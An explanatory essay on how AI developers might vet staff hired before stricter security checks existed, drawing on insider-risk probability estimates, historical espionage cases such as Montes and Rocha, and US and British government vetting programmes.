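# Vetting AI developers' existing staff when vetting is introduced late

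## Why staff hired before vetting are a separate problem

Personnel vetting means checking, before and during employment, whether an organisation can trust a person with sensitive access. Governments have long vetted the people who handle their secrets. AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, often started as small research groups that hired like other start-ups, and some tightened their checks only after foreign states became interested in their work. New hires at these developers have passed stricter checks that existing staff never faced. Late vetting means deciding what to do about the existing staff.

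In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an engineer joins an AI developer when it has sixty employees. Two people interview her, a third calls a former manager, and she starts the following Monday. Four years later, the company has a couple of thousand staff, and she looks after part of the storage system that holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The company now requires new hires to submit a history of addresses and employers, financial records and a list of foreign contacts, and then wait for a decision before they can access the weights, but it has never asked her for any of this.

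She is very probably honest, but the only evidence of this the company has gained since that reference call is from watching her work.

### What vetting does

Vetting has four steps. First, investigators confirm a person's identity and work history, check debts and court records, and ask about foreign ties and anything else an outsider could use as leverage. Second, an adjudicator weighs the findings and decides whether to grant, limit or refuse access. Third, the company opens the systems that the decision covers. Fourth, it monitors the person, who may later run up debts, fall out with a manager, or be approached by someone who wants to exploit their access.

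An initial investigation is the first full background inquiry into a person, so the investigator has no earlier file to work from. A reinvestigation comes some years later and is a much smaller job, because the investigator can compare against the old file and look mainly for changes. If the old file lists one foreign bank account and the new form lists three, the investigator knows which two to ask about.

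Most existing staff at an AI developer have no earlier vetting file. Human resources may hold a CV, a commercial criminal-records check and a note of the reference call. Applying a new standard to existing staff is usually called "re-vetting", which is a bit misleading here because for most of these people it is an initial investigation done several years late. A company that budgets for quick updates will badly underestimate the work. The investigation will also cover a period that the person spent largely inside the company, with access.

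The concern is that some staff may be agents, people who secretly pass information or access to a foreign state or another outside party. An early recruit is an agent whom the outside party recruited, or placed in the organisation, before the stricter vetting began. An early recruit may have applied for the job on the outside party's instructions, or joined in good faith and agreed to help later.

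Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes both routes as present dangers in its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its stock-market listing in November 2026. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as expecting more attempts by "individuals seeking employment under false identities", and reports its warning that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Better checks on applicants are a decent defence against future hires using false identities, but they do nothing about someone already hired under one, and very little about pressure on an honest, long-standing employee.

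### How existing staff differ from applicants

Existing staff differ from applicants in four ways, and each of them makes the work harder.

Staff hired before vetting began already have access. An applicant waits outside while the investigators work, so if they are slow, the company loses some of the new hire's time and little else. An existing employee keeps working as before unless somebody removes her access, and if she is a spy, a slow investigation gives her more weeks to copy things. It is easy to underestimate how much an ordinary login can reach. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, kept most of its code in a single repository, and anybody who could open it could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred some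 thieves, but AI agents can now read through that much material. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights. Both accounts can be true, in which case a fairly junior engineer could not reach the weights through the shared repository but could reach a great deal else, and her job title would be a poor guide to what she had been able to see.

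Staff hired before vetting already know secrets. Nobody can memorise a set of weights, but an engineer can remember how the company trained the model and which promising ideas failed, and a rival would pay well to know the failures alone. Even staff discussions of the work are valuable. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site Huxiu, reports that in early 2023 a hacker broke into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details of the design of its technology, without reaching the systems that hold and train the models. Anyone who wants that kind of information also has reason to recruit the staff who wrote the posts. Dismissal is therefore a weaker remedy than it looks, because the company can cancel an employee's login in a minute but can't stop her taking what she knows with her.

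Staff hired before vetting have employment rights and workplace loyalties that applicants do not. A company can turn an applicant down and owe her little. An existing employee has a contract, often shares that have not fully vested, sometimes a visa that depends on the job, and colleagues who will ask where she went. Some of those colleagues will vouch for her, and one of them may have to adjudicate her case. However, if the company has observed her conduct for four years, it has evidence that no applicant can offer. That evidence is good for judging carelessness, temper and judgement, but much weaker for detecting hidden allegiance, since a competent agent takes care to be a good colleague.

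Staff hired before vetting have had time to rise, and they often run the systems and teams that the new rules should protect. They administer the permissions and the logs, sit on hiring panels, and in a few cases decide whether the company will have a vetting programme at all. An agent among them could approve exceptions or learn what the investigators look for. A senior person who is not an agent can also hold up the programme by always being too busy to fill in the form. A security recruiter quoted by Huxiu complains that security teams have no veto and that executives do as they please. In the same article, a former head of security at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, says that 90 per cent of companies ignore the risk of an infiltrator among their executives, though this is his impression rather than a measurement. Still, a programme should vet executives and other senior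 staff before it vets interns.

### The basic choices

The company can exempt existing staff from the new standard and let them keep their access, which is called grandfathering. This is free, offends nobody, and keeps the people whom competitors most want to hire. But the strict standard then covers mainly newcomers, who tend to have the least access. The exempt group shrinks only slowly as people leave. If 15 per cent of it left each year, about half would remain after four years. An early recruit also has a reason to stay that the others lack.

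Re-vetting everyone is attractive because it singles no one out and is easy to explain, but it can take a long time. A developer with 2,000 existing staff that can finish 25 investigations a week would need 80 weeks. Unless it plans the order, it may not vet an engineer with access to the model weights until week 79, after it has vetted the events team.

Another option is to re-vet staff in order of their access. The company sorts roles into access tiers, which are levels of sensitivity that determine how deeply it vets the people in those roles, and starts with the top tier. Each investigation then improves safety more than it would if staff were vetted in random order. But the company has to know who can access what, and a developer with one enormous shared repository may not. Managers also have a motive to describe their own teams' work as less sensitive than it is.

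The company can instead restrict access without vetting anyone. It can remove permissions that people do not need and introduce two-person control, which requires two authorised people for a sensitive action. These measures can start within days. They hinder even an agent whom no background check would have caught, and they do not require asking staff about their debts or relatives. However, they do nothing about what people already know, and some people must still have sensitive access. They also slow work down, which AI companies mind a great deal. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote in a post quoted by AsiaOne that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

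Developers can combine these choices, and most should probably restrict access first and then re-vet staff according to the access they still have. If 300 people can reach the weights but only 40 need to, vetting all 300 at 25 investigations a week takes twelve weeks. Cutting the list to 40 first reduces that to less than two weeks, and the other 260 people don't have to fill in the long form for access to the weights. Exemption is hardest to defend for the people with the most access, who are also the people a company is most reluctant to annoy.

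### Why the question is live in late 2026

Recent cases have made it harder for AI companies to dismiss spying by their own staff as unlikely. A US jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage in January 2026, and in October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, who has pleaded not guilty, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The companies have responded partly by hiring counterintelligence specialists, who detect and stop spies.

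*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence functions in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and the chip designer Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Even with 2026 incomplete, both AI developers hired more than twice as many such staff that year as in 2025. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000.

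These counts come from an outside firm, and "counterintelligence functions" is a loose category. It may well include both analysts who track foreign hacking groups and investigators who look at employees, and it doesn't show how many of the new people, if any, are vetting existing staff.

Job advertisements give more detail about the work. Huxiu reports that in early 2024 OpenAI wanted an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience and offered $140,000 to $275,000. By 2026 OpenAI wanted a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government security clearance, who could run complex inquiries for months. The base salary was $230,400 to $500,000. Anthropic's equivalent handles technical alerts, runs investigations from start to finish and conducts sensitive interviews with employees.

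Anthropic's advertisement for that post, *Insider Risk Investigator*, lists the company's people before its data among the "most critical assets" that the team protects. In an earlier advertisement for an insider-risk investigator, Anthropic described the team's concern as risks to its "IP and trade secrets". The change may only reflect a copywriter's choice, but putting people first would suit a company that expects outsiders to approach its staff.

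Even so, an insider-risk investigator does a different job from a vetting officer. The investigator usually starts from a signal, such as an odd download, while the vetting officer works through a list of people about whom there is no signal. A company can be good at one job and hardly do the other. Both draw on the same small pool of experienced people, and Christopher Falkenberg, a former US Secret Service agent whom Ma quotes, says that demand for them exceeds supply. That shortage is a practical argument against re-vetting everyone at once, and one reason outside help might matter. NSPM-11, a June 2026 presidential memorandum, directs US agencies to offer willing AI companies help with vetting.

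The companies have said little about vetting. According to Constantin, Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told reporters that the company invests heavily in a security programme against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, and that its recent actions show the programme is working. OpenAI also points to Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, who sits on its board, and Anthropic points to David Cohen, a former CIA deputy director, who sits on its national security advisory council. These appointments show that someone at the top takes the subject seriously, but they do not show which staff have passed which checks.

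Press reports go further but are more thinly sourced. The Financial Times, as Constantin summarises it, reported that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walls off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has hired former US intelligence people to monitor its own employees, in "internal risk" jobs. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) says the New York Times reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave staff security advice during 2026, including not to drink alone in hotel bars. According to the AsiaOne article, five people said that OpenAI's staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and had taken them to top leaders and the board. One person said that in August 2026 an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure. If the five are right, people inside the company saw the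 problem nearly four years before that reassignment, and OpenAI kept hiring throughout.

Anthropic's phrase "strict personnel vetting" could cover every employee or only those who applied after a certain date, and OpenAI's statement does not mention vetting at all. The best question for an outsider to ask is what share of the people who can reach the model weights today have passed the checks that a new hire for the same role would face. A company could answer with a single percentage, without naming anyone.

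## Estimating whether an agent is already on the staff

A company about to re-vet its existing staff will want to know how likely it is that any of them is an agent. It can't look this up, because nobody has caught the agents who matter most. But it can work out how an agent could have ended up on its staff, look at how spies did so in other organisations, and estimate how many agents a workforce of its size would contain at different rates of spying.

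### Three routes

An outside party may recruit someone before she joins and then steer her towards the company. Vetting at hire is most likely to catch such an agent, because the deception already exists when the investigator looks. Applicants with false identities are the easiest to catch, because their documents, references and interviews all have to agree. A real person with a real CV and a hidden loyalty is much harder to spot. The Soviet Union, for example, recruited the Cambridge spies before most of them had any British secrets to give. In such cases the investigator depends on traces such as an undeclared trip or friendship, which a competent intelligence service tries not to leave.

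An outside party may instead recruit an employee who joined in good faith. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, says that such an approach rarely begins with a request for secrets. It may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. Vetting at hire cannot catch a recruitment that has not happened yet. At most it identifies things an outsider could use later, such as debts or relatives under a hostile government, and most people in these situations never betray anyone.

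An approach by a foreign intelligence service can do damage even if the target never becomes an agent. For example, a chief executive who had an affair with a suspected foreign agent could lose their job even if the board didn't think the affair had compromised company secrets.

Some agents are self-started, meaning that nobody recruits them and they seek out someone who wants what they have. John Walker, a US Navy radioman, had served for more than a decade when he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1967 and offered to sell naval codes. Checks at entry could have found some teenage burglaries, but no link to the Soviet Union. He spied for nearly 20 years and brought in his brother, his son and a friend.

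Vetting at hire is mainly a defence against people recruited before they join, while a late investigation can also find people recruited afterwards. If a company hired an engineer in 2021 and a foreign service recruited her in 2023, no check in 2021 could have detected her recruitment, but an investigation in 2026 would at least have three years of her conduct as an agent to examine.

### What the records of caught spies show

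The best public data come from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre that has kept a database of American spies since 1987. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017) describes the 209 people in it. US courts convicted most of them of espionage or a related crime. The rest include people who defected or died before trial, or who received immunity. Of the 209, 68 began spying between 1947 and 1979, 74 in the 1980s, and 67 from 1990 to 2015.

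The 67 most recent spies are the most useful for comparison. Of these, 60 per cent (about 40) volunteered. Among the rest, a foreign intelligence service recruited 60 per cent (about 16) and family or friends recruited 40 per cent (about 11).

A company would most like to know how many spies already intended to spy when they took the job. The split between volunteers and recruits does not settle this, because a volunteer may have taken the job in order to spy, and a recruit may have worked honestly for ten years before anyone approached him. If everyone who joined as an agent was a recruit, the split gives a rough ceiling of 40 per cent. The true share is probably well below that, because foreign services and friends also recruit people already in post.

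The ages at which spies began are consistent with a low share having already been spies when they were hired. More than half of those who began in the 1980s were under 30. Of those who began since 1990, only 16 per cent were under 30, and 51 per cent were 40 or older. Somebody who starts spying at 45 has usually been working for a while, though not necessarily for the employer he betrays. AI developers' staff are younger than civil servants, so these figures don't give a company reason to worry less about people in their twenties.

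Money was a motive for 28 per cent of the recent group, compared with 45 per cent of the people who began in the 1980s. Divided loyalties were a motive for 22 per cent. Because 68 per cent received no payment, a check for unexplained wealth, one of the more obvious ways to vet a long-serving employee, would have missed about two thirds of these cases.

All of these percentages describe people whom the authorities identified, and Herbig says there are undoubtedly more. The unidentified spies are unlikely to resemble the known ones. Volunteers most commonly began by contacting a foreign embassy, where counterintelligence officers watch, so they are probably easier to catch than people whom a foreign service quietly recruited before they applied. The authorities stopped a quarter of the recent spies before they passed anything, and clumsy spies like these must be over-represented among the known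 cases. Both effects would make people who were already agents when they joined look rarer than they are.

The recent group is also incomplete. Herbig assigns people to periods by when they began spying, so the group omits anyone who began in 2005 and was still undetected in 2015. PERSEREC's count rose from 117 in 1992 to 150 in 2002, 173 in 2008 and 209 in 2017, partly because old cases kept surfacing. One late addition is Marta Velazquez, a former US aid official. US prosecutors allege that she introduced a fellow student, Ana Montes, to Cuban intelligence in 1984, but they did not make the charge public until 2013.

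The database also covers only American citizens, and most of its cases involve government secrets. AI developers employ many foreign nationals, and most of the secrets these companies hold are commercial. The PERSEREC figures are therefore better evidence about how people come to spy than about how often people spy at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Three agents who lasted

Montes was a graduate student with a clerical job at the US Justice Department when Cuba recruited her in December 1984. The next spring she travelled secretly to Cuba for training. In September 1985 she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), where she became its leading analyst on Cuba. She held a top-secret clearance and passed a polygraph test in 1994. A colleague reported suspicions about her in 1996, and a DIA investigator interviewed her but dropped the matter. Four years later he learned that the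 FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in the government, and he saw that the few known details fitted her. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, nearly 17 years after her recruitment.

Victor Manuel Rocha went undetected for much longer. Prosecutors say he began working for Cuba no later than 1981, the year he joined the State Department, and according to some accounts he was recruited in Chile in 1973. He passed the checks for a top-secret clearance, kept it through two decades as a diplomat, served on the National Security Council staff and finished as ambassador to Bolivia. After the FBI received information about him, an undercover officer posing as a Cuban contact messaged him in November 2022. Rocha met the man three times and boasted about his career, including how Cuban intelligence had helped him get into the State Department. The FBI arrested him in December 2023, at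 least 42 years after he began spying, and he pleaded guilty the following April.

Rocha is also an example of the spies the PERSEREC database misses. He was not among Herbig's 209 subjects when she published in 2017, although he had been spying since before most of them started.

Larry Wu-tai Chin worked for China for roughly 40 years before the FBI arrested him in November 1985. Communist intelligence officers recruited him in the 1940s (accounts differ on the year), around the time he started working as an interpreter for American offices in China. He joined the CIA's foreign broadcast service as a translator in 1952, became a US citizen in 1965, and received a top-secret clearance in 1970 after passing a polygraph test. He retired undetected in 1981. A Chinese intelligence official then told the CIA that China had an agent inside American intelligence, and the FBI identified him as Chin.

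In all three cases the decisive lead came from outside the vetting system, and background investigations and polygraphs had missed these people, in some cases repeatedly. The cases don't show that vetting is useless against a prepared agent, because they are famous for how long they lasted. Applicants whom investigators turned away, or whom a foreign service never put forward because it expected the checks to catch them, get little attention. The cases do show that a clean result is weak evidence about anyone whom a capable service has prepared, and that such a person can rise a long way before being caught.

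### Evidence from technology companies

No AI developer has a public equivalent of Montes. The closest cases are a theft at Google and an unproven allegation at OpenAI.

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarises the evidence from his trial. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on Google's AI technology to a personal cloud account. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own AI company and told investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later. The FBI arrested him in March 2024.

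A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026, but on August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage charges. *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026) explains that the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The scheme is described as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing against the remaining theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company and on four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in start-ups. The law it used covers significant theft of trade secrets, whether or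 not a government is behind it.

Ding is best described as acting on his own initiative. On the verdicts that stand, he stole for his own business, so he is an agent only in the sense that he meant to take secrets to an outside company, his own. Checks in 2019 could hardly have found a plan that he began to carry out three years later. His case also suggests that an insider may need little skill, since his scheme was feeble and he still copied files for most of a year and kept his job for months afterward.

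The OpenAI case is more recent and much less certain. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the allegations. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI personnel found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, and the recorder's contents were encrypted. Security cameras had shown Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it.

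Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises a release from the local US Attorney's office, adds further allegations. On October 5 Alfozan entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag elsewhere in the building and found his wallet, his ID and a similar device. Prosecutors also say that, before the recorder appeared, he used a workplace tool to ask about the company's addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

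Someone looking behind a television found the device. The law presumes the accused man innocent, and his lawyers have asked the public to withhold judgement. He is charged with intercepting, or trying to intercept, conversations, so prosecutors can win without proving that he worked for anybody. Ma reports that they also allege he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Even if all of this is true, he could have joined OpenAI as an agent, agreed to help after he arrived, or volunteered. He started work a month before OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran, as its global head of corporate security. Outsiders can't tell whether the case reflects badly on the old vetting or the new without knowing which checks the company ran on him.

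Anthropic's stock-market filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), contains evidence of attempts to get onto its staff, but not of a known agent. The filing dates from October 26, and Constantin quotes from a later version. The company says "we have been" a target of job applicants with false identities and expects to be one again. That statement carries more weight than the warning that states and competitors could put pressure on staff, which describes only what might happen, because lawyers fill the risk section of a filing with everything that could conceivably go wrong.

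Even so, the quoted sentence does not specify how many attempts were made or whether any succeeded. Also, not every impostor is after secrets. North Korea has placed many remote IT workers in Western companies under borrowed identities, largely to collect their wages. An AI developer that finds one has found someone with a hidden loyalty, but that person may not have come to steal the model weights.

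### The chance of at least one agent

None of this evidence gives a rate, but a company can still see what different rates would imply. Suppose that each employee has the same small probability *p* of being an agent, independently of everyone else. One employee is then not an agent with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* employees are innocent with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that the staff includes at least one agent is whatever remains:

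1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For a developer with 3,000 staff it comes out as follows.

| Rate of agents | Expected number among 3,000 staff | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 95% |

The chance that a staff of 3,000 includes at least one agent passes one half when the rate is about 1 in 4,300. At that rate, a company could employ hundreds of people for decades without meeting an agent. Even in the bottom row of the table, any particular employee has a 99.9 per cent chance of being innocent, which is why false positives cause so much trouble once an investigation starts.

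Nobody knows *p*. Dividing the 67 known spies in the PERSEREC data by the slightly more than four million people eligible for access to US classified information in 2015 gives a crude starting estimate of about 1 in 60,000. The true rate of known spies is lower, because people came and went over the 25 years the data cover and some of the 67 never held a clearance. The value of *p* in the 6 per cent row is therefore somewhat above the rate of caught spies in a population that had mostly passed government vetting. Uncaught spies and the absence of vetting both push the real figure up. But a typical employee of an AI developer may interest a foreign state less than a typical intelligence analyst does, although the engineers who run the training clusters surely interest it more.

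Dividing the one arrest at OpenAI by the company's headcount would give too high a rate for the industry, because one would be choosing the company because it had a case, and the man arrested may be innocent.

A security chief who is unsure of *p* and thinks the three rates in the table equally likely should average the three chances, which gives 49 per cent. Averaging the rates first and then applying the formula gives 70 per cent, which is too high. The highest rate dominates the average rate, but the chance it produces can't exceed 100 per cent.

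The assumption that employees are independent draws is also wrong, because agents bring in other agents, as Walker did with his family, and AI developers have relied heavily on staff referrals. For a given average rate, clustering makes a company less likely to have any agents, but more likely to have several if it has one. In the extreme case where agents always came in pairs, a rate of 1 in 5,000 would give a 26 per cent chance of having any agents rather than 45 per cent, but the company would then have two, who could vouch for each other and together defeat two-person control.

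Foreign services also choose their targets, so a rate taken from the general workforce will be too low for a leading AI developer. Suppose that three states each want one person inside the company, and each has a one-in-three chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (2/3)^3, or 70 per cent, however many people the company employs. A developer with 300 staff and excellent weights is therefore not ten times safer than one with 3,000, whatever the formula implies. Within a company, agents seek access and recruiters seek people who already have it, so *p* is presumably higher for those who can reach the weights than for the events team.

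Most of these errors make the low rows of the table understate the risk, with clustering the main exception. A large developer that has never vetted its existing staff should probably treat an agent among them as a real possibility, between unlikely and more likely than not. It should distrust any consultant who offers a precise probability.

The rate *p* combines all three routes. If a quarter of agents had been recruited before they joined, an overall rate of 1 in 5,000 would mean a rate of 1 in 20,000 for that route, and a 14 per cent chance that 3,000 staff include someone who arrived as an agent. The quarter is an invented figure, but it is below the rough ceiling from Herbig's data, and it would mean that a company worrying only about infiltrators was ignoring most of its risk.

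### How growth hides the older staff

Fast hiring can make the problem of unvetted staff seem to go away without any action. For example, a developer might have 500 staff when it introduces the new standard, none of whom has passed it. It exempts them and vets everyone it hires afterwards. The company doubles in size each year, and 15 per cent of the unvetted group leaves each year. Senior access here means control over the weights, the permission systems or the hiring of people who control either.

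| Years after the new standard | Total staff | Unvetted staff | Unvetted share of staff | People with senior access | Of whom unvetted | Unvetted share of senior access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 100% | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 425 | 43% | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 361 | 18% | 120 | 78 | 65% |
| 3 | 4,000 | 307 | 8% | 160 | 112 | 70% |

The staff columns are arithmetic, but the senior-access columns depend on whom the company promotes and show only one plausible pattern. In the first year, the company creates 40 senior posts and fills most of them with experienced outsiders, who go through the new checks. After that, it mostly promotes its own people, because the engineers who built the systems know how they work and their managers trust them. The unvetted share of senior access then rises from 60 to 70 per cent, while the unvetted share of staff falls from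 43 to 8 per cent. If the company kept filling its senior posts from outside, both shares would fall.

As the unvetted group shrinks, the share of its members with senior access also rises, from 8 per cent at the start to 36 per cent three years later. Early recruits have an extra reason to stay, so they are also more likely than their colleagues to be there when promotions come. By the third year, the company could truthfully announce that 92 per cent of its staff had passed its strict new vetting, even though 112 of the 160 people with senior access had not.

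## How governments have treated staff already in post

Governments faced this problem long before AI developers did. They hired quickly for a war or a new industry, concluded some years later that they had been too trusting, and then had to decide what to do about the staff they already had. Some checked everyone, some checked only people in sensitive posts, and some exempted existing staff. There is little evidence that any of these checks caught spies. The programmes went wrong in different ways, and a company could easily repeat most of their mistakes.

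### Checking everybody

In March 1947, as the Cold War was beginning and many Americans feared that Communists had got into government, President Harry Truman signed Executive Order 9835. It created a loyalty programme for civilian employees across the US executive branch and required agencies to remove anyone they had reasonable grounds to believe was disloyal. In 1951 Truman lowered the standard of proof to a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty. According to the encyclopedia article *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)*, this effectively moved the burden of proof onto the employee.

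The programme covered everybody, but it checked existing staff less thoroughly than new hires, although existing staff already had access. According to *Security Requirements for Government Employment* (Lay 1954), a report by the Civil Service Commission, which oversaw federal hiring, the government looked up the names of the roughly 1.79 million people on the payroll on September 30, 1947 in the FBI's fingerprint files and its files on subversion. For anyone hired later, it also searched other agencies' records and wrote to former employers and references.

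To test what the lighter check had missed, the Commission took two samples of 10,000 existing staff in 1948 and 1949 and looked for their names in its own investigative records. It already held information on 40 of them that was serious enough to refer to the FBI. At that rate, a search for everyone else would have produced about 3,500 more referrals. The Commission estimated its own costs for that search at roughly $1 million, or 57 cents a name. In March 1954 it was still describing the search to the National Security Council as a possible, though expensive, improvement. By then it did not know how many of these people still worked for the government.

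Few of the 3,500 would have turned out to be disloyal, even by the standards of the time. Over the life of Truman's programme, loyalty boards received investigators' reports on 26,236 people, and the government removed or refused to employ 560 of them, about 2 per cent. At that rate, about 75 of the 3,500 would have failed. The boards were also judging loyalty, which often meant asking whether someone had belonged to a left-wing organisation, and a person could fail that test without having passed on any secrets.

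The name check could clear employees on weak evidence and flag the wrong people. Time's *Some Were Disloyal* reported an early count in which the attorney general declared 2,110,521 employees loyal beyond question, although a blank search could show only that the files held nothing under that name. Another 6,344 employees needed an FBI investigation, and 44 of these turned out to share a name with a suspect who had never worked for the government.

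Truman's biographer Robert Ferrell wrote that none of the dismissals led to the discovery of any espionage. But there were spies in the government at the time. In September 1947, Judith Coplon was working as an analyst at the Justice Department and passing information to Soviet intelligence. The FBI identified her because American codebreakers had read Soviet telegrams about an agent whose career matched hers. It arrested her in 1949, but she never served her sentence because appeal courts found fault with the FBI's methods. Larry Wu-tai Chin, the translator who spied for China until the 1980s, also worked for American government offices during these years.

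For every person the government removed or turned away, about 12 resigned or withdrew their applications. The boards dropped those 6,828 cases, so the government never learned the facts behind a quarter of the reports it had paid for. Some of these people had something to hide, and others presumably could not face a hearing or had found a better job. A company should decide beforehand whether it will finish an inquiry if the person resigns.

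### From loyalty to security

President Dwight Eisenhower replaced the programme in April 1953 with Executive Order 10450. Agencies now had to ask whether employing someone was clearly consistent with national security. The change was sensible in one respect, because a loyal person can still be careless, talkative or open to blackmail. It also gave agencies much more to look for, including drinking, criminal records and what the order called "sexual perversion", which they used to dismiss gay employees.

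The new order also tied the depth of a check to the job. Agencies had to list their sensitive positions, and the people in them were supposed to receive a full field investigation, in which an investigator interviewed neighbours, colleagues and former employers in person. A full investigation cost about $230, while a routine check, done through records and written inquiries, cost about $5 if it turned up nothing bad.

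Between May 28 and December 31, 1953, agencies reported dismissing 1,086 people whose files contained unfavourable information, only 33 of them after a hearing. Another 1,400 people with such files resigned. Fewer than a fifth of the 2,486 files contained anything about spying, subversive groups, leaking or similar matters. Criminal convictions appeared in 636 files and "sex perversion" in 207. A file could fall into more than one category, and the Commission did not list espionage separately.

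These totals were politically useful, and an interim version went into material for the president's State of the Union message. But agencies disagreed about what to count. The Commission gave the examples of a kitchen helper in a veterans' hospital and an animal attendant at the National Zoo. If an agency removed such a person over an arrest record, some officials counted the person as a security risk and others counted an ordinary dismissal. A company that reports how many people left after re-vetting will have the same problem, and the number will be very weak evidence of whether it found an agent.

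Agencies reported about 552,000 sensitive positions, but many had decided that only a fraction needed the full investigation. The army listed 250,000 sensitive positions and planned full investigations for 25,000, and the navy planned 1,500 for about 100,000. This may have been reasonable, since sensitive jobs are not all equally sensitive. However, the Commission's inspectors found that a shortage of money had apparently influenced which positions agencies called sensitive. Managers will label fewer positions sensitive if they know that each label brings a $230 expense and some weeks of disruption.

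At the end of 1953, almost 31,000 full investigations of people already in sensitive positions remained unfinished. Twelve agencies did not expect to finish theirs by June 1954. The State Department borrowed 100 investigators. Some agencies had to pause while they investigated their own security staff, and in some cases they replaced those staff or changed their duties. An AI developer should vet its vetting officers before anyone else, because they will read everyone's secrets and because a late discovery about one of them would throw doubt on every case that officer had decided.

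Delay also hurt the people under investigation. In the army, a difficult case could pass through eight levels of review, which were meant to protect the employee but prolonged the wait. One federal employee suspended without pay in August 1953 had still not had a hearing the following March. The backlog of old loyalty files awaiting a fresh decision fell from 9,022 to 4,978 within weeks, partly because agencies discovered that some of the employees had already left.

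The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* quotes an estimate for both programmes together. Between 1947 and 1956 the government screened more than five million workers and dismissed about 2,700, and another 12,000 resigned. At those rates, a developer with 3,000 staff would dismiss one or two people and about seven would resign. Resignations would probably be higher, since AI researchers can find another job more easily than a postal clerk could in 1950. The estimate comes with a warning that the programmes frightened far more employees than they removed. Nobody can measure what civil servants chose not to write, but a research company depends on people speaking freely, and it should expect them to do so somewhat less under any programme that asks about opinions and friendships.

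### Britain vets the post

British governments checked staff more narrowly. Until 1950 a security check mostly meant asking MI5, the domestic security service, whether it had anything recorded against a name. MI5 looked several times at Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, and he kept his job in atomic research even though he had been passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. He confessed in January 1950, after decoded Soviet messages pointed investigators towards him.

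A committee of officials then worked out a scheme called positive vetting, in which investigators inquire into a person's character and background instead of waiting for a bad report. Planning was well under way when Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, two British diplomats who had spied for the Soviet Union since the 1930s, fled in May 1951. Their flight alarmed the Americans, who shared atomic secrets with Britain, and pushed ministers towards a larger and more thorough scheme. The government announced positive vetting in January 1952.

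Vetting applied to serving officials according to the jobs they held. Departments listed the posts that gave regular access to the most secret material, and anyone in a listed post had to complete a questionnaire and name referees, however long they had served. Officials first expected to list something like a thousand posts, but the list later grew to many times that. Failing did not necessarily end a career, because a department could move the person to work that didn't involve secrets. This is easier in a civil service, which has plenty of such work, than in an AI company, where nearly every interesting job involves the models.

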